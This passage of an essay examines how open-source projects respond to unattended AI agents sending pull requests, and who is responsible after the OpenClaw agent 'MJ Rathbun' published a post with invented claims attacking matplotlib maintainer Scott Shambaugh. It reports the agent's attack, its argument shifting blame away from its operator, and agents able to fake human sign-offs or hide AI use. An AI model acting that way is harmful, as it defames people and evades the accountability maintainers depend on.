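Maintainers can act against an agent that ignores the rules only if they notice it. They can then close the pull request or ban the account, but the operator can open another account, as curl's banned bug reporters could. Maintainers of Vitest, a testing tool, label suspicious pull requests "maybe automated", and these close after three days unless a real person responds. This should catch an agent that never checks for replies, but it won't reliably catch an OpenClaw agent that answers comments. It could also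 close a genuine contribution from a beginner who is away for a long weekend.

Honest newcomers also face conflicting rules. Some projects require contributors to name their AI tool in the record of each change, while Requests, a popular Python library, requires them to remove any tag that credits an AI as co-author. A beginner who follows habits learned in one project can therefore break the rules of the next. Deno, a program for running JavaScript, allows AI but rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use, so a newcomer whose writing sounds slightly mechanical might have to prove they didn't use AI.

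There is little evidence on whether written policies help. Russo considered testing whether a project's stated rule for agents affected what happened to the agents' pull requests, but too few projects in his 2025 data had one.

### The Linux kernel's signature

Every change to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally make that statement. The person who signs must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant may find a bug and write the fix, but it "must never send anything itself".

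The rule came from a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable. Sasha Levin, the developer who had pushed for a written rule, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it.

The first version also asked contributors to name the AI model they had used, in a line beginning "Assisted-by". Jonathan Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons. A court might rule that a model's output infringed copyright, or a model might turn out to be prone to a particular type of security flaw. Either way, developers could find the code that model had helped to write. Corbet couldn't say whether this would ever be useful.

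In July 2026, kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026) proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" because the names in it gave free advertising to companies with proprietary models. The kernel project adopted the change, so nobody could use the line for either purpose Corbet had mentioned.

Others wanted to drop the tag completely. One argued on the mailing list that it was "not universally followed", and Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep them. He wasn't interested in statistics about AI use, but he used the tags to identify patches written with AI help, which he reviewed differently.

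The maintainers decided in October to remove the requirement. The headline of Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) slightly overstates the change. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the permanent record. LPAR objects that this will make it hard to tell whether serious defects found later came from AI-generated code. That is a real loss, but the record was already unreliable because some contributors ignored it and at least one maintainer deleted it.

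Neither line could stop an unattended agent that ignores the rules, because the agent can easily type "Signed-off-by" and a made-up name. The signature mainly works on honest people, by reminding them that they are personally responsible for the code. It also gives maintainers a name to contact when something goes wrong, and it adds little work for newcomers, who would have had to sign anyway.

### GitHub's restrictions and caps

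GitHub's settings work even if the sender never reads the rules. In February 2026, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, who already have permission to change the project's code (GitHub, 2026). In June, it added a collaborators-only option for issues.

PocketBase, a tool for building the server side of an app, restricted pull requests to collaborators because of "recent LLM spam". This blocks unattended agents, however many accounts they open, but it also blocks newcomers with good fixes. The project asks outsiders to open an issue or discussion instead, with a link to their own copy of the code. Agents can do this too, so some of the unwanted work may move to the issue tracker.

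The cap that GitHub introduced in mid-June is milder. It lets a project limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Someone who reaches the limit can't open another until one is closed or merged. Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors by adding them to a bypass list, which gives them no other rights. Pull requests opened by a person's AI agent count towards that person's limit, but drafts don't. Since August, an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

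Despite its title, GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* gives no figures from before and after the cap on pull requests. Its only comparison is of merged pull requests across the whole site, which rose from about 25 million a month in January 2023 to more than 90 million. This rise helps explain why maintainers wanted a cap, but doesn't show whether the cap works. The rest of the evidence is praise from three projects. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT wrote that the cap had made his team want to review pull requests again, since they knew nobody had just opened five or ten bad ones. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program for installing software, had a similar problem with enthusiastic users whose many pull requests needed almost identical reviews.

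These maintainers are well placed to judge whether their work feels more manageable. But GitHub chose the testimonials, and Tindle was still predicting how the cap would help with the backlog. Outsiders will find it hard to get better evidence because, as Treude and Baltes point out, GitHub's public data show a project's current settings but not when they changed. Treude and Baltes plan to compare projects that restricted pull requests with similar ones that didn't.

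The cap limits how many pull requests one account can have waiting, but not how many it can send over time. Each time a maintainer closes a bad one, the account can open another, and an unattended agent can do that within minutes. An operator with ten accounts can also have ten times as many pull requests waiting.

Most known slop doesn't come from prolific accounts. If GitHub had let each account submit only one of the 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found, across all projects, 1,074 of them (60%) would still have arrived. That limit would be far stricter than GitHub's cap. An agent can also avoid the cap by spreading its work over many projects. GitHub acknowledges that the cap "does nothing" in that case and is exploring controls that would work across projects.

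The cap restricts newcomers much less than a collaborators-only rule does. The software developer Schmalbach notes that it still lets a beginner work through one change, while limiting someone who submits a large batch of generated code.

Curl lowered its cap to two open pull requests per contributor in October, whether or not the contributor uses AI. Stenberg said the quality of AI-aided pull requests was uneven. He said many people sent a long AI-generated "word salad" instead of communicating as humans, and he suspected that some didn't understand their own changes. He wanted contributors to get each change right before sending more. His review work still grew over the next month, but it might have grown more without the lower cap.

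GitHub also plans to exempt some contributors from the cap automatically, based on signals such as an earlier merged pull request or the age of the account. This would save maintainers from keeping a list by hand, but an agent can get a pull request merged with one small, correct fix. Account age is also easy to get around. The account whose spelling corrections Neil rejected had been almost inactive since 2018, so it would have looked well established.

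### Vouching for new contributors

Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, built a system called Vouch. It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* describes how a project using Vouch keeps a list of the people it has approved and the people it has blocked. Someone the project already trusts can add a newcomer by commenting on an issue or discussion. Vouch checks the sender of each new pull request against the list. At Ghostty, it automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. Each project decides who may vouch and what they should look for.

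Vouching is a much stronger defence than banning. A banned agent can come back under a new name, but with Vouch every new name starts without access until a trusted person vouches for it. An agent could still convince someone to do so, since a language model can write a friendly introduction and discuss a bug sensibly, and Kai Gritun, the agent that emailed Nolan Lawson, already claimed several merged pull requests as a reference. But a maintainer can read a short introduction faster than a large code change, so a failed attempt takes up less of the project's time.

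Projects can also combine their lists, so that someone trusted by one project can contribute to another without having to earn trust again. This helps experienced contributors, but one mistaken approval could give an agent access to several projects.

Ghostty also uses its list to block and publicly "denounce" people who send AI slop, and it invites other projects to use the list. Like curl's public ridicule of false reports, this has little effect on someone using a throwaway account, but a person denounced by mistake could be blocked by other projects too. Such mistakes are plausible, since Codeberg reports that people who had put real effort into analysing an issue have been falsely accused of using AI. It also reports that others tell their models to hide signs of AI use.

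The system requires honest newcomers to earn trust before their first contribution. In a friendly project, that may take one short conversation. But beginners often earn trust by sending a small fix, which they can't do here until they are trusted. Nobody has measured how many beginners give up at this point.

### Codeberg's and SourceHut's bans

Codeberg, a smaller, non-profit alternative to GitHub, went further than GitHub. In July 2026, its members voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to stop hosting projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools (OMG! Ubuntu, 2026).

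Codeberg's ban is mainly on hosting AI-written projects, so it doesn't directly stop anyone from sending AI-written code to a project that people wrote by hand. Codeberg gave cost as one of its reasons. Some projects with a single developer and almost no users were using at least as much storage and computing as its largest community projects, while the price of one type of drive had risen from €700 to €3,700. Codeberg also argued that AI was damaging trust and cooperation between programmers.

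Part of Codeberg's ban could help maintainers with unwanted contributions. Under Codeberg's informal guidelines, sending AI contributions that break a project's own rules may no longer be welcome. A sender who ignores one project's policy could therefore lose access to the whole site, although they could get around this by opening a new account. Codeberg won't spend much time scanning for AI-written code and is likely to tolerate small experiments.

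SourceHut, another hosting site, is stricter. Since 10 September, new projects there may not contain original material written with generative AI, including bug reports and emails. SourceHut (2026) wrote that its reasons were mostly political and ethical, and that its biggest concern was AI's effect on the climate. People may still use AI privately to review their work or look for security flaws, as long as they write the code themselves. SourceHut relies on an honour system and won't use detection tools, but it will suspend anyone it catches lying.

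In *Codeberg Divides* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher called Codeberg's rule vague because he couldn't say what percentage of his own recent projects AI had written. He argued that if the objection was to spam and excessive use of resources, Codeberg should write rules against those. He has a good point about resources, because a host can measure their use but usually can't tell who wrote the code. But such rules wouldn't satisfy members who object to AI on principle.

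An operator who hides an agent's involvement can probably stay on either site as long as nobody looks closely, while a newcomer who learned to program with AI and admits it would have to work differently or go elsewhere. In *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, on the game engine's forum, a commenter raised the same problem with calls to ban AI altogether and considered AI-detection programs far too inaccurate to enforce a ban.

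### Would a fee or deposit help?

Charging people to submit work would partly replace the effort that AI has removed. But none of the ten types of countermeasure that Hora and colleagues found involves a payment, so projects seem to have little experience with charging fees.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit a security report, perhaps refundable if the report was a proper one. He thought this would probably slow down the bad reporters a lot, but it seemed hostile for a project that tries to be as open as possible. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting the money, and he expected managing it to be painful.

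A deposit might deter agents like the one zk0x sent to hunt for bounties. If each pull request had required a $10 deposit, refundable only after a merge, the agent's 90 rejections alone would have cost $900, more than zk0x's estimate of its earnings. Opening new accounts would not have avoided this cost, because each submission would still have needed its own deposit.

The same deposit would be unfair to beginners. Afroz and colleagues found that projects merged fewer than half of one-time contributors' pull requests in 2025, so a typical newcomer would be more likely to lose the money than to get it back. Ten dollars also means much more to a student in a poor country than to a company in a rich one, and a company might willingly pay far more to advertise its bug scanner.

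A project could instead keep the deposit only when a submission was careless, but a maintainer would then have to justify that judgement to the person who lost the money. A fee may also discourage someone who finds a dangerous security flaw by chance from reporting it, and the project needs that report.

### Should a project judge the code or its sender?

Many of these limits treat identical code differently depending on who sent it. The agent in the matplotlib case objected to this, and many programmers make the same objection more carefully, arguing that a correct fix helps users no matter who wrote it. Rules about the sender also tend to penalize contributors who disclose AI use. Godot, for example, rejected de Icaza's tested fix because he had disclosed that AI wrote it. Brown (2026), in *Zack's Kernel News*, asks whether identifying AI patches matters "if what we really care about is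 the quality of the patches themselves".

Torvalds also opposes banning AI coding tools, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). But the kernel still requires a human to sign off on every patch, so it does not accept AI-written code from an agent acting alone.

One reply is that maintainers can't judge the quality of code without spending time on it, and Qi and colleagues found that a project's own tests can miss a lot. Reviewers have to decide how closely to look before they know whether the code is good, and the sender's record is one of the few clues they have. Kroah-Hartman wanted the kernel's tag to help with that decision.

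This is a good reason to use the sender as a clue, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban. Such clues can go out of date quickly, as signs of AI in curl's bug reports did between 2025 and spring 2026.

Treude and Baltes report that OpenAI's Codex project refuses all outside code for a different reason, which is that writing the code "is comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". If maintainers can have an agent write a fix whenever they want, a stranger's agent saves them little work, even when its code is good. A clear description of the problem may be more useful to them. Alejandro Revilla, who founded the payment software project jPOS, has suggested that contributors send AI prompts, which the maintainers would improve and run themselves. Treude and Baltes found no project that worked this way.

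The argument about beginners' tasks is more decisive where it applies, because even excellent code from the agent couldn't have given a beginner the practice that matplotlib's issue was meant to provide. Hora and colleagues found two policy changes at other projects that also barred AI from easy issues that came with instructions. But such tasks are a small part of most projects' work, so this argument can't justify a general ban.

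This argument is also stronger against unattended agents than against beginners who use AI. A beginner can learn a lot by asking a chatbot to explain unfamiliar code. Matplotlib allows this, but some other policies are stricter. For example, yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, forbids AI for any kind of contribution.

Someone has to maintain code after it is merged. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, therefore accepts AI-assisted changes only if contributors test, understand and explain them, and answer review comments themselves, according to Schmalbach. This rule excludes unattended agents but still allows careful people to use them.

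Requiring a person who understands the code lets a maintainer ask why it works as it does before accepting it, and means at least one person has learned enough to help again. People who favor judging only the code can fairly reply that this doesn't guarantee later support, because human contributors leave too. A student who understands a change in June may have lost interest by December, and the maintainers then have to repair it without help.

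The written policies suggest that many maintainers care more about talking to a person than about whether a person wrote the code. Of the 281 policies, 78 ban AI from comments and discussions, almost twice as many as the 42 that ban it from code. The policy of Nix, a tool for installing software, reads "Human communication must remain human." This rule can be hard on newcomers who aren't confident in English, and some projects accommodate them. Directus, a system for managing data, lets contributors use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write.

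## Who should answer for what an unattended agent does?

Most projects' rules assume that a person is responsible for every contribution. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the AI policies of six open-source organisations and found that only LLVM and matplotlib dealt with agents acting on their own. The other four put responsibility on "the contributor" and don't cover a contribution that no person has looked at. One of the four, the algebra library SymPy, received a pull request from the agent MJ Rathbun in the same week as matplotlib did. Someone on SymPy's mailing list pointed out that the policy assumed a responsible human, while for the agent "no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Manita proposed an amendment, but SymPy closed it without merging it.

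The comment on the mailing list is a prediction, so it doesn't settle who ought to answer for what an agent does. Answering for something can mean explaining it, repairing the damage or taking the blame, and these duties may fall on different people. In the matplotlib case, the candidates are the operator, the makers of OpenClaw, the model providers, GitHub and the agent.

### The operator

The operator had by far the most control. This person chose the agent's task, accounts and models, told it to blog about its dealings with people on GitHub, and could switch it off at any time.

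The operator could easily have expected the agent to publish something false or offensive about somebody eventually, even though nobody could have predicted that it would attack Scott Shambaugh in particular. Language models sometimes generate false claims, and this one had instructions to post often and, in its personality file, not to stand down. The operator had also isolated the agent's machine and accounts, which suggests some awareness that it might act unexpectedly.

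In the statement Shambaugh quotes, the operator says "I did not instruct it to attack your GH profile" and denies having reviewed the post. Even if true, this defence shows only that the operator didn't intend the attack, not that they took any care. Someone who could read a post before publication but tells the agent "you respond, dont ask me" has chosen to let it publish whatever it writes. One reader of Shambaugh's blog compared the defence to pulling a trigger without looking. Another thought it was closer to leaving a gun where a monkey could find it. The second comparison fits better because it describes carelessness about a danger rather than a harmful act.

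Unattended agents are meant to run without supervision, so an operator can reasonably skip checking every line of code or every routine comment. But a post about a named person could do much more harm, so the operator should still check it. Reading the 1,100-word post about Shambaugh would have taken about five minutes.

The defence also covers only the time before publication. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally and left it running. By then, the operator knew that something had gone wrong and could have read the post, taken it down and stopped the agent, but chose to leave the post online.

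### Does a boss who corrects an employee afterwards bear less blame?

In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent argued against blaming operators. It wrote that a boss can retrain, warn or dismiss a human employee, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its prompt. It also pointed out that its operator's instruction not to waste tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) on arguments came only after the matplotlib incident. It concluded that a boss who corrects an employee afterwards "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand".

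This conclusion seems backwards. Suppose employees at two shops each insult a customer. One boss had told the staff to be polite, and the other had said nothing about manners until the customer complained. Most people would blame the second boss more.

Knowing about a danger makes someone more blameworthy mainly if they do too little about it. A warning can be too little, for example if a boss knows that the employee ignores instructions. This is a real concern with agents because a line in a prompt is weak protection, but it's a reason to add stronger controls rather than to stay silent. The best case for the agent's version is that a boss who gives a warning must have seen the danger and can't claim to be surprised. But if that made the boss more blameworthy, operators could reduce their blame by never thinking about what might go wrong.

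The agent was also wrong about what an operator can do. The operator can rewrite the agent's personality file, remove its GitHub login, require approval for its commands or delete it, which is far more power than a boss has over an employee. The agent added that it can operate only within the parameters it was given. If so, that is a reason to hold the operator more responsible, because the operator set most of those parameters.

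### The makers of OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger and OpenClaw's other developers controlled the software's defaults, including the standard personality file, and let operators decide whether a person must approve commands. The file's advice about checking before public actions suggests that the developers foresaw the general danger.

OpenClaw's developers had no access to the agent once it was running, so they couldn't have stopped this attack then. They could have made OpenClaw ask for approval before publishing anything, unless the operator turned that off. This might not have helped at matplotlib, given how little the operator wanted to hear from the agent, but the operator would at least have had to choose whether to let it publish. The developers are more responsible when an operator leaves the defaults alone than when, as here, the personality file has become much more combative than the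 standard one.

OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, as open-source licences normally do. Such disclaimers are reasonable, because few volunteers would give software away if they had to answer for everything strangers did with it. Matplotlib's maintainers depend on the same principle. But a disclaimer is meant for people who use the software, and Shambaugh was not using OpenClaw when its agent attacked him. The disclaimer alone can't settle what the developers owe to people in his position.

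### The model providers

Model providers decide how to train their models and who may use them. They know that some people will use the models to harass others, and a model could have refused to write a personal attack on a volunteer. But this request may not have looked like harassment. The model's input may have contained only standing instructions to blog, a closed pull request and a personality file with instructions to push back.

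The case for blaming the model providers is weaker because the operator regularly switched between them. Still, one model presumably wrote most or all of the attack, so its provider could have caught the text even without knowing what the agent had done earlier. Nobody outside knows which provider that was. Shambaugh also notes that the large companies' safety filters can't help when people run open models on their own computers. The operator is then the only person who could step in.

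### GitHub

GitHub hosted both the pull request and the agent's blog. Its current *Terms of Service*, in effect since April 2026, allow it to remove content that breaks its rules and to suspend any account at any time, with or without a reason. GitHub can't read everything before publication and would struggle to distinguish this attack automatically from an ordinary angry post, so its responsibility mostly begins when someone complains.

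In this case, Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account, so it is hard to blame the company for leaving it up. But he wants platforms to have a duty to enforce rules on identifying agents and their operators.

Under the terms, users also release GitHub from claims that arise from their disputes with other users. Maintainers who use GitHub have therefore accepted some risk from strangers, but the clause doesn't release the strangers themselves from those claims.

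### The agent itself

The agent probably chose to attack Shambaugh, in the sense that no person selected the target or the words. But it has no money to pay for the damage, and penalising it would achieve little because its operator can copy it or restart it under another name. It apologised and went on submitting code elsewhere. The apology may have been better than nothing for Shambaugh, but it gave no assurance about what the agent would do next.

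Moderators can still stop an agent without holding it responsible. Matplotlib's *Community management guide* lets them ban an agent or bot immediately, but they should file a code of conduct report if they want to ban a human permanently from all the project's platforms. This distinction is sensible because a hearing is of little use to an agent, and a quick ban protects everyone else.

In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, compares agents to dogs and their wild relatives. If a Pomeranian bites you, you can sue its owner, but a wolf has no owner to sue. Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and whether a responsible person controls them. He classes the matplotlib agent as a fox, meaning that it is not very dangerous and has no owner.

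That classification was already wrong when the interview appeared in July, because the operator had come forward in February. Weinstock also holds that whoever makes an agent is responsible for what it does and for what any agents it creates do. By that principle, Rathbun's operator was responsible for it even before coming forward. He more usefully compares stray dogs to agents that people "set and forget", which may keep running long after their task has ended. People who stop paying attention to an agent should still be responsible for what it does.

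Weinstock mentions proposals to let people sue an AI system directly, much as they can sue a corporation. This would help a victim only if the agent had assets or insurance. Otherwise, an operator could avoid liability by using an agent that owned nothing.

### Who can accept the risk for a maintainer?

An operator who runs an agent accepts risks to their own machine and accounts, such as deleted files or a large bill. The maintainers who would receive Rathbun's code, and might be written about on its blog, had not agreed to any risk.

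People do impose small risks on each other without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians. We accept this partly because drivers have to take care, pedestrians benefit from roads too, and accident victims can usually find out who was driving. By contrast, nobody checked Rathbun's posts, the maintainers got code they often didn't want, and the operator stayed anonymous. An operator who reviewed anything the agent wrote about a named person and gave a working contact address would be much more justified in running an agent without asking every maintainer first.

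Calling the project a "social experiment" makes the operator's position worse, because it had no ethics review. University researchers who experiment on people normally need approval from an ethics board, partly because someone who wants to see the result is a poor judge of the risk to others.

One possible answer is that maintainers of a public project, by inviting contributions, have agreed to receive them. An older version of Matplotlib's *Contribute* page includes the sentence "This project is a community effort, and everyone is welcome to contribute." Matplotlib's current guide encourages specialists who can implement an improvement themselves to submit it as a pull request "right away".

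A project's invitation to contribute exposes its maintainers to bad code, duplicate fixes and people who argue with their decisions. If the project has no rule about agents, an operator can reasonably assume that the invitation includes an agent's code, at least until a maintainer objects. SymPy was arguably in this position, because its policy dealt only with humans who used AI tools.

Matplotlib required a human who understood the change, so its invitation to contribute didn't cover code that the operator had never looked at. But breaking this rule did little harm, and if the agent had left after Shambaugh closed the pull request, the maintainers would have lost only a little time.

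An invitation to send code doesn't cover a post attacking a maintainer's character, and the old welcome was followed directly by a requirement to obey the code of conduct. But people don't need a maintainer's consent to criticise him. A human contributor could have written a harsh post about Shambaugh's decision, and people who run widely used software have to put up with some harsh criticism.

Rathbun's post therefore wronged Shambaugh because it presented invented details as fact and no person had considered whether they were true, not because he hadn't consented to criticism. A human critic has at least read the post, can be asked for evidence and risks their own reputation if the claims are false. Shambaugh had not agreed to the risk of unexamined false claims, and the operator had no right to accept it for him.

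### What the terms and tools already assign

GitHub's rules allow a "machine account", used only for automated tasks, if a human sets it up, accepts the terms, provides a valid email address and takes responsibility for its actions. Several people may direct the account, but its owner "is ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Users are also responsible for their content and "any harm resulting from it". The rules make no exception for actions the owner didn't order or know about. But an ordinary free account doesn't require a real name, so the person responsible doesn't have to be identifiable.

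The companies that sell AI coding tools also put most of the responsibility on their users. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined 18 policy documents from seven providers and the documentation for GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, users should not rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming their accuracy. Its commercial terms make customers responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose. Cursor's terms make users solely responsible for the results of a feature that runs code without manual review.

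The company wrote these clauses, which divide responsibility between it and its customer. They are weak evidence of who should answer to a third party, such as a maintainer who never agreed to the terms.

Farrag and Saber then looked at what the tools record at nine steps, from assigning a task to deploying the finished code. The records mostly show that someone acted, not that they checked the work. For example, GitHub's audit log records that a person submitted a review, but the documented fields don't include whether the reviewer approved the change or what they assessed. The tools also differ in whom they name. Copilot's commits (saved code changes) list the agent as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code can post replies to reviewers under the person's own account, labeled in the text as written by the tool.

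Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the AI's suggestions, but one of its products can evaluate a pull request itself and approve it if the risk is below a limit the user has set. The user is still responsible for the result, even if they set that limit months earlier and never saw the change.

Farrag and Saber studied documents, not how people use the tools. They also had to correct themselves often. Other readers rechecked eight claims that something was undocumented and refuted five. The central finding, that nothing records whether the user carried out the required check, held up on a second reading of the documentation, but a missed page could still overturn it.

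The same gap affects the matplotlib case, although OpenClaw was not among the tools. The public record might look the same whether the operator read the attack and let it through or never saw it. Better records would also protect careful operators, who could show what they had checked.

### Can responsibility be missing by design?

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions leave nobody who can be held accountable. They define accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a community, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. They think that in some cases no suitable actor exists, whereas most earlier research treated failures of accountability as obstacles that better standards or audits could remove.

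They developed 20 questions from 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They then applied them to OpenClaw, using its documentation, a security analysis and Shambaugh's account of the attack, and found 17 of the 20 conditions that they think prevent accountability. These are some of their answers:

| Question | Answer for OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| Is a specific person in the organisation accountable for harm? | No, it has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner |
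| Is it clear which organisation is accountable? | No, several are involved and the licence disclaims liability |
| Can anyone trace the harm to a decision or person? | No, nobody registered the agent and the causes can't be reconstructed |
| Can human oversight keep up? | No, the attack came too fast for anyone to intervene |
| Can the person formally responsible intervene? | No, there is no central kill switch |
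| Can people tell the agent from a human? | No, it used a human-like identity |

The total of 17 overstates the problem, because many large open-source projects have hundreds of contributors and a licence that disclaims liability, and any current AI system would fail a question about whether it is a natural person. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one case and that OpenClaw's unusual autonomy may have raised the total.

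Some of the answers are also doubtful for the matplotlib case. OpenClaw's developers had no kill switch, but the operator could stop this agent. The attack came too fast for oversight only because the agent didn't have to wait for approval. Rathbun had a human-sounding name, but readers could tell it was an AI agent because its post accused Shambaugh of prejudice against AI agents. The first two gaps were largely due to how the operator had set up the agent.

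The broader claim is partly true by definition. Nguyen and colleagues say that no effort can produce accountability while an arrangement stays as it is, but any effort that succeeded would count as changing the arrangement. They do distinguish gaps that existing measures can close, gaps that need new rules, and gaps that nothing can close, such as an AI system's inability to feel remorse. Most of what went wrong at matplotlib falls into the first two groups. An approval step might have stopped the post, and a rule requiring a verified owner would have given Shambaugh someone to complain to.

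Their argument is much stronger as a description of what happened after the attack. The operator should have explained it at once, but nobody could force them to. The open-source community could ask questions and express disapproval, but that has little effect on someone anonymous. The operator later came forward without giving a name and shared only selected evidence. A person was therefore responsible throughout but was not accountable in practice.

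The opposing view is that the operator who deploys an agent is always responsible for its conduct. Shambaugh took this position in his reply on the pull request. The rule is simple and gives operators a reason to watch their agents. But it can be unfair if a stranger's hidden instructions take over a carefully supervised agent, or if a software fault skips an approval step that the operator had turned on. Farrag and Saber cite the idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

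Responsibility can also be spread among many people. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to organise project materials and send an update. If the agent sends confidential information to the wrong group, the cause could be the vague request, the agent's plan, a faulty plugin or the system's settings. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that trigger each other's behaviour, and leaves open whether the owner, the software's developers or the model provider is at fault. Weinstock imagines thousands of layers of agents giving each other orders, with no way to trace harm back to any person.

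Even in these cases, an operator who still exists can usually do things nobody else can, such as stop the agent, show what it was told and help undo the damage. It therefore makes sense to expect this of every operator, and to base blame on how much care they took. Where no actor can truly be accountable, Nguyen and colleagues suggest making a human liable "regardless of fault", which comes close to the rule that the operator always answers for the agent.

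The matplotlib case is one of the easier ones. No known plugin failure or chain of agents came between the operator and the attack, and the operator says they told the agent not to ask. OpenClaw's developers may still deserve criticism for their defaults, and so may the provider of whichever model wrote the post. That doesn't reduce what the operator owes Shambaugh, because several people can each be fully responsible for failing to prevent the same harm.

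## Can an agent's operator be traced and held liable?

To get compensation for an attack like Rathbun's, a maintainer would have to identify the agent's operator and then prove a legal claim against that person. In the United States, identifying the operator is often possible, but proving the claim is harder, partly because an operator who never read the post can use that fact as a defence. Most AI defamation cases so far have been against companies whose chatbots invented accusations, so they are only a partial guide to how a court would treat an individual operator.

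### Finding the operator

Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh had earlier asked anyone claiming to run the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key on one of its accounts. This would have shown that the person controlled the account, but not who they were. He later found a few clues to the operator's location and demographic, which he kept private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt.

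A claimant must eventually name the defendant, but in the US can usually start by suing an unknown "John Doe" and asking the court to allow a subpoena, an order to hand over records, to the company that hosts the account. GitHub would be the obvious place to start, since it is likely to have an email address, the internet addresses used to log in, and payment details if the account ever paid for anything. The claimant can then subpoena the email and internet providers. If the agent ran on a rented server, the hosting company probably has a payment card on file. If it ran at home, the broadband provider has a name and street address. Rathbun also had an account on X, according to Nguyen and colleagues, so X might have records too.

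The US Constitution protects anonymous speech, so courts generally want some evidence before they unmask an anonymous writer. In *Doe v. Cahill*, an influential 2005 case, Delaware's Supreme Court required the claimant to try to notify the writer and to produce enough evidence on each point within the claimant's control to justify a trial. A public figure did not have to prove what the writer had been thinking, since that is nearly impossible without knowing who the writer is. The court refused to unmask the writer, who had insulted a town councillor online, because it considered the insults opinion. Other states use different versions of this test. A maintainer may therefore have to show that an agent's post contains false statements of fact before learning the operator's name.

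Nguyen and colleagues argue that the agent was the only visible actor in the matplotlib case, so observers had no basis for blaming anyone else. That fairly describes what the public could see, but a court could have ordered GitHub to reveal more.

The companies that supplied the AI models may have the most useful evidence, because their records could show whether the operator asked for the attack. But Rathbun's operator used several providers, so a claimant would have to ask each one to search for the post. The claimant would also have to act quickly, because providers often delete such records within weeks. Providers may refuse to hand over the text of messages, citing a 1986 US privacy law that stops many communications companies from giving it to private litigants without consent. It is unclear how far that law covers instructions sent to an AI model. If the operator runs the model on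 their own computer, no outside company has the messages.

Using several models, or a self-hosted one, mainly makes it harder to prove what the operator did. It does much less to hide who the operator is, because GitHub's records are the same whichever model the agent uses. To stay hidden, an operator would also need a throwaway email address and a way to disguise their internet connection, and would have to use both every time. Even after learning the operator's name, a claimant may be unable to hold them liable if they are in another country. Many US states also allow only a year to sue for defamation, and several rounds of subpoenas can use up much of that time.

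### Which parts of the attack could be defamatory?

Defamation is the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a Delaware court opinion, lists five elements under that state's law. The statement must be defamatory, the defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the claimant, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and the claimant must suffer an injury. The claimant must also show that the defendant was at fault.

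Some of these elements are easy to prove here, because the post named Shambaugh and many people read it. It also shouldn't matter much that software published the post, since the operator had told the agent to create the blog and post on it often.

The content of the post is a bigger problem for the claim. An insult that nobody can prove true or false is not defamatory in US law, although calling something an opinion doesn't protect it if it implies a false fact. These are the main types of statement in the attack:

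| Statement about Shambaugh | Fact or opinion? | Value to a claim |
|---|---|---|
| He was prejudiced and a hypocrite | Mostly opinion about facts given in the post | Little |
| He had made similar speed-ups himself | Fact, apparently true | None |
| He rejected the code out of insecurity | A guess about his motives, probably opinion | Little, unless it implies undisclosed facts |
| The invented details | False statements of fact | Some, if they would damage his reputation |

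The claim would therefore depend mostly on the post's invented details, which were only part of it. A false detail would count only if it made people think worse of him. Much of what made the attack unpleasant, including its mockery of his motives, is probably lawful.

The maintainer would also face a financial risk. California and many other states have laws against lawsuits meant to silence public debate. An operator could use such a law to demand evidence early in the case and, if the claim failed, make the maintainer pay the operator's legal fees.

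### What if the operator never read the post?

A claimant who is a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a lack of reasonable care.

Shambaugh was probably a private figure when the agent attacked him. The attack made him much better known, but the Supreme Court has held that defendants can't turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. The operator could argue that Shambaugh had joined a public controversy over AI contributions by enforcing matplotlib's rule. That argument seems weak, because he had only closed a pull request with a short comment.

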